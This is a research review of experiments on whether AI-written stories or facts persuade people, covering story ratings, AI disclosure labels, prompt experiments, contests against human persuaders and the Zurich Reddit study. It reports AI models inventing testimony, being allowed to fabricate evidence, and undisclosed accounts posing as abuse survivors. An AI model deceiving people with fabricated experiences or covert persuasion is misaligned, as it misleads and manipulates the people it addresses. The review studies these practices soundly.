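To compare AI stories with human ones, Appel and colleagues collected 100 written by students and 100 by ChatGPT. They gave each student a topic, such as "a creative saleswoman", and 50 minutes at a computer without internet access to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT, which then ran on the older model GPT-3.5. Each of the 380 readers saw one story, and nobody mentioned AI until the end.

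The students' stories were slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's (4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.21). Readers found the two sets about equally enjoyable, original and thought-provoking. On average, they couldn't reliably tell which stories ChatGPT had written, although frequent chatbot users did somewhat better.

Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The largest difference was in words such as "I" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the students' words and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. In a mediation analysis, ChatGPT's lower use of pronouns accounted for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. But the researchers didn't vary pronouns independently of other features, and stories that use "I" often may also contain more dialogue or more intimate events.

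If pronouns explain the weakness, it may matter little for personal anecdotes. ChatGPT almost always told its stories in the third person, but both it and the students were free to choose any narrator. A model told to write as a parent whose son was hit by a car has to use "I" and "my".

Newer results are more favourable to AI. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, readers rated the AI stories higher and did about as well as chance at guessing who wrote them. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that people liked the AI stories most when they believed a person had written them.

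With only three stories on each side, one weak human story could produce much of that difference. The 200 stories that Appel and colleagues used give a more reliable average, but for a model that is several generations old. Neither experiment measured persuasion. Together they suggest that readers who don't know a story's origin will find AI fiction about as good as fiction by students or by the three human authors, and possibly better.

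### The effect of an AI label

Messingschlager and Appel (*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, 2022) isolated the effect of labelling a story AI-written by using only stories written by people. They told some readers that the author was an AI and others that it was a person called Mika J. Baker. In the first experiment, 325 people in Germany read about either a couple saying a last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Readers who thought an AI had written the story were less absorbed (4.35 against 4.91 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.45). This difference was about twice the one Appel and colleagues found between the students' texts and ChatGPT's.

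The second experiment, with 489 people in the United States, added science fiction. The AI label again reduced absorption in stories about everyday life (*d* = 0.45). The reduction for science fiction was smaller and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.17, *p* = 0.06), and the difference between the two reductions was significant (*p* = 0.03). Everyday stories were more absorbing than science fiction when credited to a human, but not when labeled as AI-written.

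Messingschlager and Appel attribute this to what readers expect of an author. A machine has no everyday experiences, such as missing a flight or parting from a lover, but readers may think it well suited to write about a technological future. Both science fiction stories featured robots, so the result may apply to stories about machines more than to science fiction in general. If the explanation is right, the label should harm a personal anecdote at least as much as it harms everyday fiction, because an anecdote depends even more on someone having lived through the events. This is an extrapolation, since all the stories in these experiments were fiction.

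The label's effect did not vary significantly with readers' attitudes to AI, openness to new experiences or interest in technology. Messingschlager and Appel ran these experiments before ChatGPT came out, but the penalty has since appeared in a much larger body of work. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which Manav Raj, Rob Seamans and their colleague Berg used poems and stories by ChatGPT. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* notes that the penalty could shrink, or even reverse, as AI writing becomes more common.

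Lower absorption and lower ratings don't always change what readers do. In the German experiment, the label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the story. But willingness was low under either label, averaging only 1.79 on a five-point scale, so it had little room to fall.

Abel and Johnson provide a better test of behaviour in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025). They gave 654 people the opening of a story that an AI tool had written in the style of the author Jason Brown, told only half of them that it was by AI, and measured how much money or work they would give to read the rest. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that readers who said they valued human work were mostly unwilling to pay extra for it. But readers can want to know how a story ends without accepting its message, and Chu and Liu found that the AI label reduced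 agreement with the message.

A machine source may also weaken a story more than it weakens a set of facts. In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), 228 people heard a message correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines, either as a story or in a non-narrative form, and in either a human or an AI voice. The human voice influenced attitudes more, and its advantage was larger for the story. This would make sense if listeners judge facts partly by their content but judge a story by whether the speaker could have lived it. Each of the four groups had only about 57 people, so the experiment could only roughly estimate how much larger the advantage was.

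### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, compared AI-written stories with a factual text. Their main analysis covered 1,654 parents in the United States, who read about two versions of 2050, one after limited climate action and one after strong action. Some read a formal report. Others read letters that GPT-4 wrote in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or the parent's own child, using the child's name, age and location. All three versions drew on the same climate projections. The letters were fiction even without a label, because a letter from 2050 can't be a true account.

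The stranger's letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points and the child's by 0.54, but neither increased support for a package of climate policies. Compared with the report, the stranger's letters changed support by −0.01 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and the child's by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters raised the share who did so by three or four percentage points, but the confidence intervals ran from a two-point fall to a rise of nine or ten, so a modest effect on donations remains possible.

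The groups were no longer fully comparable by the time of this analysis. Powdthavee and colleagues counted only parents who had opened both versions of the future: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the 2,422 parents who passed the earlier checks were spread evenly across the three groups, about 82% of the report group had opened both, compared with 64% of the stranger-letter group and 59% of the child-letter group. The parents who stayed with the letters were probably more interested, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were, yet the letters did not increase policy support.

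Why didn't empathy carry over? Parents who felt more empathy also supported the policies more, by about 0.52 points for each point of empathy. If empathy caused that support, the stranger's letters should have added

0.63 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33 points.

The actual change in support was about zero, so the letters had a separate effect of −0.31 in the statistical model. The researchers suggest that the letters may have reduced support in some other way. A simpler explanation is that parents who already favour climate policy also feel more empathy for future generations. In that case, raising empathy would not raise support, and the −0.31 would be a by-product of the model.

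The letters made the good future seem more attractive and the bad one worse, but they also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. This may have partly offset their persuasive effect, since parents who thought the good future unlikely were less supportive of the policies. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't show that pessimism caused the lower support. Still, a campaigner who asks a model for a moving description of success should check whether readers find it believable.

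### Writing oneself into a story

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write the stories themselves with help from AI. Their system uses four language-model agents to question a person about their life, write the start of an event in that life, plan how the event might unfold, and offer short continuations whenever the person pauses. In one experiment, participants imagined a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to training grants. In another, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Participants knew the events were imaginary.

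One comparison group read an expert's story about the same broad issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Neither experiment included a purely factual message. The main outcomes were policy support and psychological closeness, which is how much a risk seems to touch one's own life. The table gives the system's advantage in standard deviations.

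| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness were almost the same for both topics, but the effects on policy support were very different. For science funding, even the system's lead over the expert's story means little, because that story, about a girl whose cancer was cured, didn't increase support. Subtracting one figure from the other shows that its readers ended up 0.06 less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated.

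Familiarity may explain part of the difference between the topics. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system increased support by 0.32 compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among the others, it made almost no difference. But for the satellite experiment, the researchers had also replaced the two questions on policy support with seven sliders, partly to leave more room for high scores. The larger effect could therefore be due to the questions as well as the topic.

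It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Spending six minutes describing how a policy would harm you might be persuasive even without AI, and no group wrote about the topic unaided. An analysis of 23,496 suggestions found that the AI mostly supplied concrete details, while participants supplied the feelings and the first-person point of view. This division was partly deliberate, because the researchers had told the model not to attribute thoughts or emotions to the participant.

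The results offer little evidence that absorption explains the gain in support. In a mediation analysis of both experiments together, the system made people more absorbed than the expert's story did only to the extent that it made the issue feel closer. Closeness on its own accounted for 0.15 standard deviations of that gain, and absorption on its own for none. As with the letters, these figures are based on correlations between people's answers.

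### Composite stories from real residents

Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, used AI to write stories based on real events. A US school district with about 50,000 students had collected thousands of comments on redrawing its attendance zones. The researchers picked out 2,480 that described personal experiences. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then combined three to five comments at a time into a story with a single first-person narrator and links to the original comments. After human review, the district published 124 of the 190 stories.

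A composite like this falls between a retelling and fabricated testimony, because the events happened but not all to the same person. One parent objected that the team had "just created an avatar parent". The links should let readers check the story against its sources, but the researchers judged them accurate only 55% of the time across the 20 stories they examined. In the district, visitors opened a link in 12% of active sessions.

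The researchers also ran an experiment with 198 parents from around the country. Each read four stories about school zones in one of four versions: mostly events, mostly opinions, a mix of both, or lightly edited comments from residents. AI wrote the first three versions. There was no version with statistics. On five-point scales, parents respected the people in the event-based stories more than those in the opinion-based ones (3.72 against 3.29) and trusted them more (3.64 against 3.26).

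This agrees with what Kubin and colleagues found for human experiences, but it doesn't show that AI improved on the residents' own words, because the significant differences all came from comparisons with the opinion-based stories, not with the original comments.

Parents' views on changing school zones did not shift more in one group than in another. But the test was weak. Each group had only about 50 people, and everyone read stories on both sides of each issue, so a story in favour could cancel out one against. To test whether the stories persuade, the researchers would have needed to show some parents only one side.

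The parents gave these ratings before they learned that AI had written the stories. Afterwards, many were unconcerned, but several were upset, especially those who had read about experiences, and some felt scammed. Readers who have sympathised with a narrator may feel tricked when they learn that the narrator doesn't exist, whereas they can disagree with an AI-written opinion as they would with any other.

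Before anyone mentioned AI's role, 48% of those who read the mixed stories suspected AI was involved, as did 28% of those who read comments the residents had written themselves.

People with a stake in the district's decision were more accepting. The researchers interviewed 21 of them and explained how the stories were made, and only five criticised the use of AI. Most thought it reasonable, given the number of comments and the human review. They may also have held back criticism out of politeness, since they were talking to the research team over video, while the parents in the experiment typed anonymous answers. Even so, a label explaining why an organisation used AI and who checked the result may do less damage than one disclosing only that AI wrote the story.

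### When a response to a story changes opinions

The letters increased empathy and the residents' stories increased respect, but neither detectably changed views. The As-If Machine made both of its issues feel closer but produced a large change in support only for satellite security. People's existing opinions may matter more than how strongly a story affects them. Many American parents have heard years of argument about climate change, so one more letter gives them little reason to reconsider. Few people have an opinion on protecting satellites, and a vivid account of a day without satellites could be most of what they know about the issue.

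These studies are only loosely comparable, because parents read letters, while users of the As-If Machine wrote about their own lives. Adding the child's name and age to a letter gave no advantage over the stranger's letter, so personal details alone don't seem to be enough. In the science funding experiment, the system changed the views only of people who knew little about the subject. If this holds for anecdotes too, an AI-written story about an obscure local by-law would be more likely to change minds than one about abortion or guns.

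## AI told to tell stories against AI told to give facts

The study using letters from 2050 compared stories with a factual report on a single issue. Hackenburg and colleagues made a much wider comparison, using live conversations about 707 political positions. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times, each time talking with one of 19 language models. Most of the models had instructions to persuade them. The positions included building homes on scrubland in the green belt and stripping citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist groups.

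Before and after the conversation, participants used scales from 0 to 100 to answer three questions about the policy, such as whether it would have good consequences. A control group chatted about a non-political topic, such as cats or office work.

### Eight ways to persuade

In most of the persuasive conversations, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy. The table gives the effect of each strategy prompt relative to the basic prompt, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest and highest average number of checkable claims across four sets of conversations, two of them from the first experiment.

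| Prompt | Strategy | Effect | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, evidence and expert opinion | +2.29 | 8.0–21.8 |
| Mixed | Any combination of the other strategies | +1.37 | 3.4–12.4 |
| Debate | Many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | +1.26 | 3.9–12.8 |
| Norms | Showing that other people agree | +0.04 | 3.3–12.0 |
| Basic | None | 0 | 1.6–4.3 |
| Storytelling | Stories of personal experience | −0.02 | 2.2–6.9 |
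| Moral reframing | Appeals to the user's own values | −0.78 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first, then arguing | −1.53 | 0.9–2.5 |

Telling a model to use stories worked about as well as letting it choose its own approach. The difference was not detectable (*p* = 0.92), and its standard error of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.4. The information prompt beat the storytelling prompt by about 2.3 points, with a confidence interval of very roughly 1.9 to 2.8.

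Stories still persuaded people. Relative to the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. The storytelling prompt's effect was therefore about 8.3 points, or nearly four-fifths of the information prompt's. If opinions were as spread out as in the drug experiment by Freeman and colleagues, the gap between stories and facts was about 0.09 standard deviations (*d*). A random person from the information group would then be more persuaded than a random person from the storytelling group about 52.5% of the time.

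The difference is small but more reliable than most in this field. The information prompt was more persuasive than the storytelling prompt in all four sets of conversations, which covered hundreds of issues and many models. People don't seem to have tired of the stories, since models sent between 6.3 and 6.8 messages per conversation under both prompts in the main part of the third experiment.

The mixed prompt let a model tell a story whenever that seemed useful and cite evidence the rest of the time, but that model persuaded people less than one that concentrated on evidence. The mixed prompt described six strategies, and models using it made far fewer claims, so this result doesn't contradict the finding by Allen and colleagues that a story and statistics work well together.

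### What the storytelling prompt asked for

The prompt instructed the model to begin with a short personal story about a sympathetic character, include emotional details and invite the user to share similar experiences. The story had to be about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person", rather than about the model itself.

The model's stories were fabricated secondhand testimony, since it had not spoken to anyone and could at best adapt an account from its training data. The covert AI accounts on Reddit claimed experiences as their own, but this model did not have to. A first-person version might have earned more trust, as it did for the speakers Hagmann and colleagues studied, but the immigration canvass gives little reason to think it would have changed more opinions.

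The storytelling prompt told models to work relevant facts into their stories, and the models made at least as many checkable claims as they did under the basic prompt. The experiments therefore compared stories containing a few facts with conversations containing far more facts, and did not test a pure anecdote like the one about Daniel.

The models appear to have followed their instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations for how much they used each strategy, and under every prompt the assigned strategy scored highest. But nobody checked these grades against human judgments, and they measured how much a model used stories, not how well it told them. Even the best models in the experiments are now several generations old, and in at least one study since then, people rated newer AI fiction more highly than human-written fiction.

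In these experiments, the gap between the information prompt and the others was, if anything, wider for better models, because they could supply more evidence. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 10.4 points with the information prompt and 8.5 with the others. GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, moved it by 15.5 and 10.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that storytelling and similar strategies were less effective "as implemented by the LLMs in our context", and that people might respond better to the same strategies from a human.

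### Do more claims mean more persuasion?

The researchers attribute the information prompt's success to **information density**, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts for 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of extra persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

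This figure can be used to predict how far the information prompt should have beaten the storytelling prompt:

predicted lead = 0.30 × (claims with information prompt − claims with storytelling prompt).

| Conversations | Extra claims | Predicted lead | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| First experiment, second conversation | 5.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
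| Second experiment | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Third experiment | 14.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The predictions are close, which suggests that stories may have been less persuasive mainly because they took up space that could have held more facts. The test is partly circular, since the figure of 0.30 comes from the same conversations. But the storytelling and information prompts are only two of the eight used to get that figure, so the predictions could have been much further off.

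This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomised the prompts, and a prompt changes many things about a conversation at once. The information prompt also told models to correct misconceptions, explain abstract ideas with analogies and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these could have persuaded people, while the extra claims had no effect.

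Eight prompts are also too few to establish how strongly claims and persuasion are correlated. The estimated correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect.

Prompts that led models to make more claims were not always more persuasive. In the third experiment, models with the norms prompt made 12.0 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models with the basic prompt, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. Models with the mixed prompt made 12.4 claims and were 2.8 points more persuasive than those with the norms prompt. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt was slightly more persuasive than the information prompt, even though it led to fewer claims (5.7, compared with 8.9).

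The content of the claims probably explains part of this. With the norms prompt, the AI was asked for figures on local support and endorsements from respected people. Those are easy to check, but they give a reader little reason to think a policy would work. Persuasion may depend on the number of good reasons that are new to the reader, which a count of checkable claims measures only roughly.

Participants' impressions fit that reading. After each conversation, they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Across the prompts, this rating correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00), a higher and more precise estimate than the one for claims. But people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something, so the rating could be partly a result of persuasion.

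Research in other countries has found similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. It also warns that research on AI persuasion has focused on public policy and on people in the US and UK.

### When users tell the stories

In the *Beyond One-Way Influence* debates, changes of stance went together with personal stories, which at first looks like evidence for the other side. The study had 266 participants in the United States and covered 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants in two of the three groups argued for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite view.

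Hardly anyone changed their mind. On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot moved by an average of 0.87 points in either direction, and those whose chatbot had information about their background moved by 0.93. People who only read a statement and could search the web moved by 0.75. The chatbot's position shifted much more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one.

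The participants told these personal stories, not the chatbot. Exchanges that included them were the most likely to lead to a change of stance, on either side of the debate. People who describe their own experience may be taking the question seriously, or they may be persuading themselves. Either explanation would be a reason to let users tell stories, but the finding doesn't show that a chatbot's stories persuade.

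The study was also not designed to compare strategies. The chatbot chose its own strategies, and another model labelled them afterwards, with 73.3% accuracy in a human check. A chatbot might tell a story because a user already seems sympathetic, which would make stories look more persuasive than they are. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoid this problem because they assigned prompts at random. They also had hundreds of times as many participants.

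### Inaccurate facts and invented people

The information prompt made models more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a search-enabled version of GPT-4o to score the accuracy of claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of claims across all three experiments were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% with other prompts but 62% with the information prompt. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, it fell from 82% to 72%. The drop was about 5 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and about 28 points for xAI's Grok-3.

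The information prompt also increased the number of claims, so the number of false ones rose steeply. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. At the accuracy rates above, that works out to more than nine inaccurate claims in a typical conversation with the information prompt and about two at most with the others.

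The accuracy scores reflect how reliable the models' facts were but provide almost no evidence about whether their stories were true, so they don't show that storytelling is the more honest strategy. A fact-checker can look up a figure for hospital waiting times, but not a conversation that a model claims to have had online. A message could therefore combine a story about an invented nurse with one correct statistic and score 100% for accuracy.

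In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether inaccuracy helped the models persuade people or was just a by-product of producing so many claims. They told Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, that it could make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. They then compared 1,840 people who talked with this version with 961 who talked with the same model under the ordinary information prompt.

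Permission to fabricate did not make the model more persuasive. The estimated effect was −0.73 points (confidence interval −1.74 to 0.28). But the model seems to have made little use of the permission, since about a quarter of its claims were already inaccurate under the ordinary prompt and that share rose by only 2.5 points. The result is good evidence that this particular instruction didn't help. The experiment did not test invented experiences, and it provides only weak evidence about what a determined liar could achieve with invented statistics.

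A second analysis supports this conclusion. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive in any of the experiments. Someone who wants to change minds therefore seems to gain from making many claims, whether or not they are true.

### AI against expert human persuaders

If a supply of facts makes AI persuasive, AI should beat even skilled people, who can't type or recall facts as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. People in the UK rated one of ten policies, texted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The AI always used the information strategy that had worked best before.

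The human persuaders had strong incentives, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
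| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders could use any strategy they liked. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than the human persuaders in them.

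This is a useful check on the prompt experiments because these stories came from people. If stories failed only when AI told them, the human storytellers might have done noticeably better than the human fact-givers. But the evidence is indirect, because the persuaders chose their own strategies, described them from memory, and may have turned to stories when they were short of facts. The 71% figure also combines storytelling with listening and appeals to values, two strategies that did worse than storytelling in the prompt experiments.

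Facts gave the human persuaders no clear advantage over the other approaches either. That makes sense if the benefit depends on how many facts a message contains. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues then removed AI's advantage in speed and length by making one version wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of roughly 50 words. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

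People who talked with the slowed version rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. These changes fit the idea that the slowed version differed mainly in giving less information. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so the result can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of shorter or slower messages. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

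Coaching gives a second test. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to about four and a half. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but this could have been chance (*p* = 0.20).

The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI is harder to explain by the number of claims each made. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 made it 4.2 points less persuasive. The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the slowed AI. If equal proportional cuts reduced persuasiveness by similar amounts, the debaters would have been three to four points less persuasive than the slowed AI.

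So the debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have picked better claims or responded more closely to what the other person had said. They may also have done things that a count of claims leaves out, such as perhaps using a well-chosen example. In the researchers' own analysis of all the conditions, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, though this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The number of facts explains most of AI's lead over people, but other skills may also matter.

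### Giving money

Stories may do better on outcomes other than opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. This resembles the older finding that statistics are better at changing attitudes and stories are better at changing intentions.

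Their last experiment measured real donations to Save the Children, the same charity as in the Rokia experiments. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had a conversation about something else, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, although its instructions were to supply facts. A fact about what a pound can do for a child may itself be moving, so the contrast between "emotional" stories and "cold" facts looks too simple.

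The experiment shows that a fact-based message can change behaviour substantially when the facts are about what the behaviour would achieve. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new donation decision was undetectable. The experiment doesn't show that facts raise more money than stories, because it had no AI that told a child's story.

### Whether people know that they are talking with AI

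Listeners who know or suspect that the speaker is a machine have good reason to discount its personal stories, but they can still accept its statistics, much as they would accept those on a website.

In the prompt experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study might involve talking with an AI model, and asked beforehand how much they trusted "new AI technologies like ChatGPT". After the experiment, they told participants that AI had written the messages, but many must have guessed earlier. A story about someone the speaker had met online would have sounded odd to those participants, which may have put the storytelling prompt at a disadvantage.

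For stories to be as persuasive as facts, hiding the AI's identity would have to add 2.3 points more to the effect of stories than to the effect of facts. The 2025 experiments can't rule this out, because the researchers did not vary what people believed about their partner.

Disclosing that AI wrote a message may weaken a story more than an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But an AI label did weaken the stories that Chu and Liu tested, and in the small experiment on vaccine myths, a human voice helped the story most. However, these results come from different studies with different topics and measures.

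Seeming human does little on its own to make an AI more persuasive, at least when the AI argues from facts. People rated the slowed version as more human than the fast one, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it was less persuasive because having less to say outweighed any benefit from seeming human.

People are also poor at noticing when they are being misled. In the contests with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the other person's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (*r* = 0.05). If people can't tell when a checkable claim is false, they are unlikely to do better with an invented experience they can't check, so their only protection may be suspecting that the speaker is a machine.

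### What remains after months

Stories might catch up with facts over time, since their effect faded much more slowly than that of statistics in the experiment with imaginary products. The information prompt's immediate effect was about 1.28 times the storytelling prompt's, so the two would become equal if stories kept 1.28 times as large a share of their effect. For example, if facts kept 36% of their effect after a month, stories would need to keep 46%.

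Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month but did not report the results by prompt. A conversation with GPT-4o had at first moved opinion by 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0, so the conversation's lead had almost disappeared. The information prompt's lead over stories could have shrunk in the same way.

Facts from AI do have some lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again between five and ten months after they had talked with an AI or a human persuader. The fact-based AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The study had no storytelling AI for comparison, and statements about a real policy that stays in the news may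 be easier to remember than a count of restaurant reviews.

### A direct test

The prompt experiments come close to answering whether AI anecdotes persuade better than AI facts, but they leave out the case that worries people most, in which a reader takes an invented first-person story for a real person's experience. Testing it would require at least four groups:

| | Under a human name | Disclosed as AI |
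|---|---|---|
| AI-written first-person story | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| AI-written facts of equal length | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether fabricated testimony persuades more than facts when readers don't know the source. Disclosing that an AI wrote the message may reduce the effect of the story (group 1 minus group 2) and of the facts (group 3 minus group 4). Comparing those two reductions would show whether readers discount an AI's claimed experiences more than its evidence. The researchers would need to test many different stories and issues, and report follow-up results separately for each group.

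The experiment would have to be large. In the third prompt experiment, opinions varied by about 16 points around what people's initial views predicted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.3 points between two groups, researchers would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² / 2.3² ≈ 760

people in each. Detecting a difference of the same size between the two losses from disclosure would take about 1,500 per group, or 6,000 in all. That is far more than most experiments on stories have had, but less than a tenth of the number who took part in the prompt experiments.

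## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit that claimed personal experience

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran accounts on a Reddit debating forum without telling users that language models wrote the comments. The comments included invented first-person stories, and some of the accounts claimed to be abuse survivors or counsellors. The researchers counted how often the comments changed someone's mind but never compared stories with facts, so their results are much weaker evidence about anecdotes than the publicity suggested.

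### How the experiment worked

The forum, Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against, and every direct reply must challenge it in some way. Posters who reconsider their view because of a comment award that comment a **delta** (∆). *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, gives the example of a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects and gave a delta to someone who argued for paying all teachers more.

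The researchers' system skipped posts that needed knowledge of anything after December 2023. It assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised.** The models also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had made these guesses from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
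- **Community-aligned.** A version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after extra training on past comments that had won deltas.

In the first two conditions, the replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

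| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Generic AI | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human users | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

Tailoring comments to personal details about the poster made little or no difference. Assuming the three groups were about equal in size, personalised comments led generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −7 to 10.

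The community-aligned comments did about half as well as the others, and a rough calculation suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04 against the generic comments). Training the AI to imitate past winners may have made it less persuasive, but this condition also used one model instead of three, so the training may not be the reason.

### How far ahead of people the AI was

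The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but not to human writers. The human rate comes from ordinary users who chose which posts to answer, so the comparison between AI and people is much less reliable than the comparisons between the AI conditions.

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. The political scientist Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that this exclusion could explain the whole effect, because the AI may have been most persuasive on the posts that survived.

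A worst-case calculation suggests that it can't. With groups of equal size, the average success rate was 0.146, so the 478 comments won about 70 deltas. Suppose that none of the 583 discarded comments won any. The AI's success rate would then be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 0.066,

which is still more than twice the unrounded human rate of 0.027. Only the community-aligned comments, at about 0.04, would be too close to the human rate to tell apart. The deletions could have exaggerated the AI's lead, but they are unlikely to have created it.

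The human rate may also be easy to beat, since it includes every direct reply to a post, however little effort went into it. Munger points out that very few users would take the time to write as much as a model does. Length probably matters. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) analysed 3,016 pairs of human-written replies from the same forum, with one reply in each pair that had won a delta and one that hadn't. Of the nine features of posts and replies they examined, reply length was the strongest predictor of success.

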